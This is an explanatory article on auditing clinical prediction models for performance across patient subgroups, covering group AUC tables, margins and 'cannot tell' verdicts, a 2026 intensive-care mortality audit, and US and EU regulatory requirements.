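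Neither training nor selecting a model for the worst group protects groups left off the list of those being evaluated. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that optimizing for the worst listed group may not improve results for an omitted group, or may allow a solution that makes it worse off. A hospital that trains for the worst racial group, for example, should still check whether performance has fallen for patients on dialysis.

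### One model, separate models or more data

A single model trained on all patients is the sensible starting point because most of what predicts death or disease is the same across groups. A worst-group method is worth trying alongside it when the model is simple, the worst group has plenty of cases, and that group's AUC is still rising as developers add data. The hospital should adopt the method only if the gain appears on new patients.

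Separate models make sense when the same measurement means something very different in one group and that group is large enough for its own model. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) simulated a group of 300 and a group of 100, with 30 predictors, three of which had different effects in the smaller group. Separate models did well for the larger group and poorly for the smaller one. A single model that only added a term for group membership could not capture the different effects. Partial sharing, in which the groups share a common model and depart from it only where the data support it, gave the best results.

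*Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* applied partial sharing to suicide risk. The method gave the most equal AUCs in three of five comparisons between groups. In the other two, a single model without group-specific effects had more equal AUCs but ranked people less well within each group. Separate models also have a practical drawback, because a hospital needs to know a patient's group before it can choose a model.

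More data is often the better solution when a group has too few cases to learn from. Pfohl and colleagues recommend recruiting more patients from the group or collecting new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. When real patients are hard to find, some researchers generate synthetic data. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, 2025) produced 565,154 synthetic chest X-rays, balanced by sex and by race and ethnicity. They trained a model first on these and then on about 66,000 real X-rays from Boston.

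| Test data | Overall AUC, real images only | Overall AUC, synthetic first | AUC gap by sex and age, real only | Gap, synthetic first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.772 | 0.798 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Stanford (CheXpert) | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.781 | 0.295 | 0.315 |

AUC rose on every data set in all eight groups defined by sex and age. On PadChest, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups still grew because the best-served group gained more. The order of training also mattered, since AUC in Boston did not improve when Moroianu and colleagues mixed the synthetic and real images.

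Synthetic images cannot fully replace images from real patients. The generator was trained on data from the same Boston hospital, which included only 2,452 X-rays from Asian patients, and it produced 97,903 synthetic X-rays from these. When Moroianu and colleagues grouped the Boston patients by sex and race, Asian women were the only one of the eight groups whose AUC did not significantly improve.

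## Reporting the results and reaching a verdict

A minimum or macro-average AUC doesn't show how many patients it depends on, so readers also need the results for each group to judge a model. The hospital needs a rule, chosen before the test, for turning those results into a decision.

### A table to copy

Suppose a hospital tests a model that predicts deterioration on the ward, using 12,700 patients grouped by preferred language. Staff respond to predicted risks of 20% or more. Before the test, the hospital decided that no group's AUC should be more than 0.05 below the overall AUC. The overall AUC was 0.81, so each group's AUC must be at least 0.76.

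| Preferred language | Patients | Cases | AUC (95% interval) | Predicted cases | Cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Verdict on AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 800 | 0.83 (0.81 to 0.85) | 790 | 62% | 15% | Close enough |
| Spanish | 2,500 | 250 | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.85) | 245 | 60% | 15% | Close enough |
| Chinese | 2,000 | 200 | 0.70 (0.66 to 0.74) | 150 | 30% | 10% | Worse |
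| Other | 200 | 20 | 0.68 (0.55 to 0.81) | 18 | 35% | 14% | Cannot tell |

The summaries go underneath, with the groups named.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.81 |
| Size-weighted average | 0.81 |
| Macro-average | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.68 (other languages, 20 cases) |
| Minimum without the smallest group | 0.70 (Chinese, 200 cases) |
| Gap | 0.15 (English minus other languages) |

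Recalculating the minimum AUC without the smallest group shows whether a few patients produced the low value. Here the minimum rises only from 0.68 to 0.70, and the 0.70 is based on 200 cases, so the hospital has a real problem. Chinese speakers are the first concern, even though their AUC is not the lowest. The model also predicted only 150 of their 200 cases, and staff would respond to fewer than a third of them.

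The calibration and threshold columns matter because groups with similar AUCs can have different error rates. *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* (Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.930 for women and 0.905 for men. But among people without dementia, the model wrongly flagged about 26% of men, compared with 15% of women.

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, also recommend comparing AUC between groups only alongside calibration. The 41 studies they reviewed contained 62 fairness metrics, only 18 of them proposed for healthcare. They gave their highest rating to three metrics, each with conditions: AUC parity, subgroup net benefit, and a comparison of how often a model flags patients from different groups who have the same legitimate risk factors.

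Eleven of the 62 metrics compare how well a model ranks patients, but neither the minimum nor the macro-average AUC is among them. The metric most similar to the minimum AUC is worst-group recall, the lowest sensitivity in any group. Matos and colleagues advise caution with worst-group recall because one small group with a poor result can determine its value. The same is true of the minimum AUC. They rate cross-group AUC as inadvisable until researchers have tested it further, which is a reason to use it for diagnosing problems with the model rather than for reaching the verdict.

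These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, and the review includes no experiments. Van Calster co-wrote the review, and its advice on AUC follows his earlier guidance, so the review and that guidance are not independent support for using AUC. The review is more useful for pointing out that most fairness metrics come without confidence intervals and that researchers have not settled how many patients a fairness evaluation needs.

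### Close enough, worse or cannot tell

The margin is the largest shortfall in AUC that the hospital would accept. Subtracting it from the comparison AUC gives a line, and each group's interval then leads to one of three verdicts:

- **Close enough:** the whole interval is above the line.
- **Worse:** the whole interval is below the line.
- **Cannot tell:** the interval crosses the line.

Researchers use similar reasoning in drug trials to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. A more exact version also accounts for uncertainty in the overall AUC. The auditor resamples all the patients, recalculates the difference between the group's AUC and the overall AUC each time, and compares the interval for that difference with the margin.

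The margin should be based on what a lower AUC would mean for patients. Suppose scores are normally distributed with equal spread among cases and non-cases, and staff flag 15% of non-cases. A model with an AUC of 0.81 finds about 58% of cases, and one with an AUC of 0.76 finds about 49%. A hospital that accepts a margin of 0.05 therefore accepts missing roughly ten more of every hundred cases. Clinicians and patients can discuss the number of missed cases more easily than a difference in AUC.

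A margin borrowed from another field is harder to defend. Ez-zizi and colleagues compared error rates and treated ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 as acceptable, a range related to the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law. With the same range for AUC ratios, a group with an AUC of 0.72 would pass against a reference of 0.90.

The same margin can also mean different things at different levels of performance. Matos and colleagues point out that AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from 0.70 and 0.60. They would prioritize minimum acceptable performance for every group over parity. A hospital can set both a floor and a margin, and judge each group's interval against the floor in the same way.

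A narrow margin requires a lot of data. Suppose a group's true AUC equals the comparison figure of 0.80, and 10% of its patients are cases. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the group needs about 60 cases for an 80% chance of the verdict "close enough" with a margin of 0.10, about 230 with a margin of 0.05, and about 650 with a margin of 0.03. Hospitals will be tempted to widen the margin once they see their intervals, so they should record the margin and their reason for choosing it before the test.

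### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

In the language example, the interval for patients with other languages runs from 0.55 to 0.81 and just reaches the overall AUC. A significance test on only 20 cases would therefore show no significant difference, although this group has the lowest AUC in the table.

Cummins, Gerber and colleagues (2025), in *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, concluded that their model "demonstrates good fairness" across racial and ethnic groups. The AUC was 0.852 for White patients, 0.913 for Hispanic patients and 0.974 for Asian patients. But the test set had only 25 Hispanic patients, two of whom died, and 16 Asian patients, three of whom died.

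Three deaths and 13 survivors make 39 pairs, so the AUC of 0.974 means the model misranked one pair. If the model had ranked one of the three patients who died below every survivor, the AUC would have been at most 0.67. If the model's true AUC in both groups were 0.86, the standard errors would be about 0.17 for Hispanic patients and 0.14 for Asian patients. Cummins and colleagues mention the small samples and call for more validation, but they give no intervals for the groups and claim good fairness in the abstract. The verdict for both groups should have been "cannot tell".

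Ez-zizi and colleagues are more careful, publishing an interval for every group and writing that the absence of a strong signal is not "proof of equity". Their results show why the interval should decide the verdict. The ratio of false positive rates between Asian and White patients was 1.24, just under their limit of 1.25, but its interval ran from 1.09 to 1.41, so the true ratio could be above the limit.

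### Handling many comparisons

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If the hospital wants to say that the model performs worse for a particular group, it needs a correction such as Bonferroni's, which makes each confidence interval about 50% wider when there are 18 groups.

The claim that the model is close enough in every group needs no correction for multiple comparisons, provided that every group has to pass. If the model is truly unacceptable in one group, it has to pass in that group to pass overall, and with a 95% interval this happens only about 2.5% of the time. Adding more groups cannot make a wrongful pass more likely, because each one is another test the model has to pass.

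Testing more groups makes a model that deserves to pass less likely to do so. Suppose a model is equally good in five groups, and each has an 80% chance of the verdict "close enough". If the errors are independent, all five will pass only about a third of the time. With 18 groups, the chance is about 2%. A hospital should therefore decide in advance which few groups determine the verdict, and treat bad results in the others as possible problems to check on new patients.

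### The 2026 intensive-care audit

In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day…*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks that use data from the first six hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital within 30 days. The test set had 9,806 patients from the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV, of whom 1,042 died. The fairness audit covered the network that also used electrocardiogram measurements and radiology reports. Its overall AUC was 0.897.

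The audit compared 18 groups defined by race, sex, age and type of unit. It flagged a group if its AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall figure (below 0.867), or if its average predicted risk was more than two percentage points from the observed death rate. The table below adds the three-outcome verdict for race and age, with numbers of deaths calculated from the published rates.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | AUC (95% interval) | Predicted minus observed risk (points) | Published flag | Verdict on AUC |
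|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,465 | 608 | 0.888 (0.877 to 0.900) | +0.4 | None | Close enough |
| Black | 895 | 69 | 0.906 (0.872 to 0.936) | +2.4 | Calibration | Close enough |
| Hispanic | 348 | 28 | 0.878 (0.808 to 0.937) | +0.7 | None | Cannot tell |
| Asian | 272 | 33 | 0.881 (0.827 to 0.931) | −1.8 | None | Cannot tell |
| Other or unknown race | 1,826 | 305 | 0.914 (0.898 to 0.929) | −3.0 | Calibration | Close enough |
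| Aged 18–49 | 1,968 | 114 | 0.955 (0.942 to 0.968) | +0.4 | None | Close enough |
| Aged 50–64 | 2,842 | 253 | 0.901 (0.881 to 0.918) | 0.0 | None | Close enough |
| Aged 65–79 | 3,156 | 360 | 0.878 (0.860 to 0.895) | −0.5 | None | Cannot tell |
| Aged 80 or over | 1,840 | 315 | 0.853 (0.829 to 0.875) | −0.3 | AUC | Cannot tell |

The minimum AUC is 0.853, for patients aged 80 or over. Leaving out the smallest group, Asian patients, does not change it. The macro-average is 0.893 over race and 0.897 over age, so a reader could not tell from either average that the AUC is low among the oldest patients.

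The AUC for patients aged 80 or over is clearly below the overall AUC. Ismukhamedova and colleagues write in a caption that the group intervals overlap the overall estimate, but the interval for this group ends below it, at 0.875. Even if the interval were widened to correct for 18 comparisons, it would still end below the overall estimate, at about 0.888. AUC also falls steadily from the youngest age band to the oldest, which would be unlikely by chance alone.

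It is less certain that the shortfall exceeds the 0.03 margin, because the interval includes the 0.867 threshold. If we assume normal error and a flat prior on the true AUC, the chance that the true AUC is below 0.867 is about 89%, so a shortfall larger than the margin is likely but not established.

The same data could lead to any of the three verdicts, depending on the margin. The group would count as worse with a margin of 0.02 and as close enough with a margin of 0.07. Ismukhamedova and colleagues give no clinical reason for choosing 0.03.

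The rule's verdict is "close enough" for nine of the 18 groups, "cannot tell" for the other nine and "worse" for none. The published audit flagged only two groups for AUC, which could leave readers thinking that the other 16 had passed. It did not flag one of those 16, a medical intensive care unit, because the unit's AUC was 0.8673 and the threshold was 0.8669. It did not flag Hispanic patients either, but their AUC could be as low as 0.81.

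Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths in most groups. With an AUC near 0.90 and a margin of 0.03, a group that should pass needs about 380 deaths to have an 80% chance of passing. Only the White, male and female groups had that many.

The audit by Meng and colleagues left out patients of unknown ethnicity, whose high death rate suggested that the model might have a low AUC for them. Here, the merged category of other or unknown race, which includes such patients, also had a high death rate (16.7%), but it had the highest AUC of any racial category. The model was poorly calibrated for this category, predicting about 250 deaths when 305 occurred.

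For Black patients, the model instead predicted too many deaths, about 91 when 69 occurred. The third calibration flag was for a mixed category of other intensive care units, where the model predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred. The study gives no intervals for these errors. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that all three are real but that none is certain to exceed two percentage points. For Asian patients, who had no flag, the interval would run from about six points too low to two points too high.

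Ismukhamedova and colleagues suggest correcting the risks separately for these groups before any hospital uses the model. Their method, temperature scaling, multiplies every patient's log-odds by one number. This moves risks towards or away from 50%, but a group whose risks are generally too high may need everyone's risk lowered. Any correction by race also raises the question of whether the hospital should use race to set a patient's predicted risk, and 69 deaths are few to base a correction on.

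The audit does not give sensitivity or false positive rates by group, so the threshold columns would be blank. Staff would have to flag 37 of every 100 patients overall to find 90% of deaths, but readers cannot tell how those flags, or the missed deaths, would be divided among groups.

The results also apply only to Boston. Without retraining or the electrocardiogram and radiology inputs, the networks' AUCs fell to about 0.83 in Bern, 0.77 at Stanford and 0.72 to 0.73 in a database of 208 American hospitals, where the researchers could reconstruct only 18% of the input variables. These drops are larger than the shortfall for the oldest patients in Boston, so another hospital would need its own audit.

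### What to do after "cannot tell"

A hospital that cannot tell whether a model serves a group well enough still has to decide whether to use it.

| Option | Who bears the risk | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data before using the model | All patients whom the model would have helped in the meantime | Enough new cases will arrive soon |
| Use the model only for other groups | Patients in the uncertain group, if the model would have improved their care | Usual care is probably better for that group |
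| Use the model for everyone and monitor it | Patients in the uncertain group, if the model ranks them badly | The model probably improves on usual care, and staff can catch its errors |

The hospital can collect data without exposing anyone to the model's errors by running the model in the background and hiding the scores from staff, but this can take a long time. If the true AUC for patients aged 80 or over is 0.853, an auditor would need about 4,800 of them for a 50% chance of showing that it is below the line of 0.867. An 80% chance would require about 9,700, more than five times as many as in the audit.

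Restricting use could hurt the patients it is meant to protect. People aged 80 or over were 19% of the patients in the audit and 30% of the deaths. For them, the important comparison is between the model and what doctors would otherwise use, even if the model works better for younger patients. The earlier SAPS-II score had an AUC of 0.793 over all patients in the same test set, but Ismukhamedova and colleagues do not report its AUC by age. An auditor should calculate that AUC for the oldest patients before anyone excludes them.

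Monitoring needs a stopping rule and a named person who can withdraw the model. It will detect only large problems quickly, because with 500 patients aged 80 or over in a year, the interval around their AUC would extend about 0.04 on either side. Using the model also changes the data. If staff respond to a high score and save the patient, that patient counts as a non-case with a high score, which lowers the AUC even though the model worked as intended. The hospital should therefore also review missed cases and record what staff did after each alert.

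Monitoring should continue after a group has passed. Matos and colleagues describe a ten-year study of models that predict complications after surgery in American veterans' hospitals. For pneumonia, the difference in accuracy between Black and White patients grew over time, because accuracy fell further for Black patients.

Patients in the uncertain group bear the risk in two of the three options, and they rarely have a say. The hospital should involve some of them in the decision and tell clinicians which groups have a "cannot tell" verdict.

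### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, calls for researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and to describe how they addressed fairness. It does not prescribe a fairness metric or margin. Matos and colleagues say that this and similar guidelines treat fairness metrics with "caution and minimal specificity", partly because researchers understand the metrics poorly.

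The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing performance in relevant patient subgroups in its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft is not binding. The FDA put the final version on its fiscal year 2026 "B-list" of guidance to publish "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). In October 2026, Taylor reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

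Many hospital models may never undergo FDA review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The agency has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most because it found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. It has recently loosened its approach to decision-support software, and Congress has asked it whether it needs new powers to oversee performance after deployment.

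A 2024 anti-discrimination rule from the US health department requires providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not require an AUC for each group. Another department rule required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the fairness of their predictive tools. In December 2025, the department proposed removing that requirement, so a hospital that wants group results from a vendor would be safer requiring them in the contract.

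The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring a table of results by group. For high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, the instructions must describe performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, "when appropriate". The Act originally gave manufacturers of these devices until August 2027 to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to August 2028.
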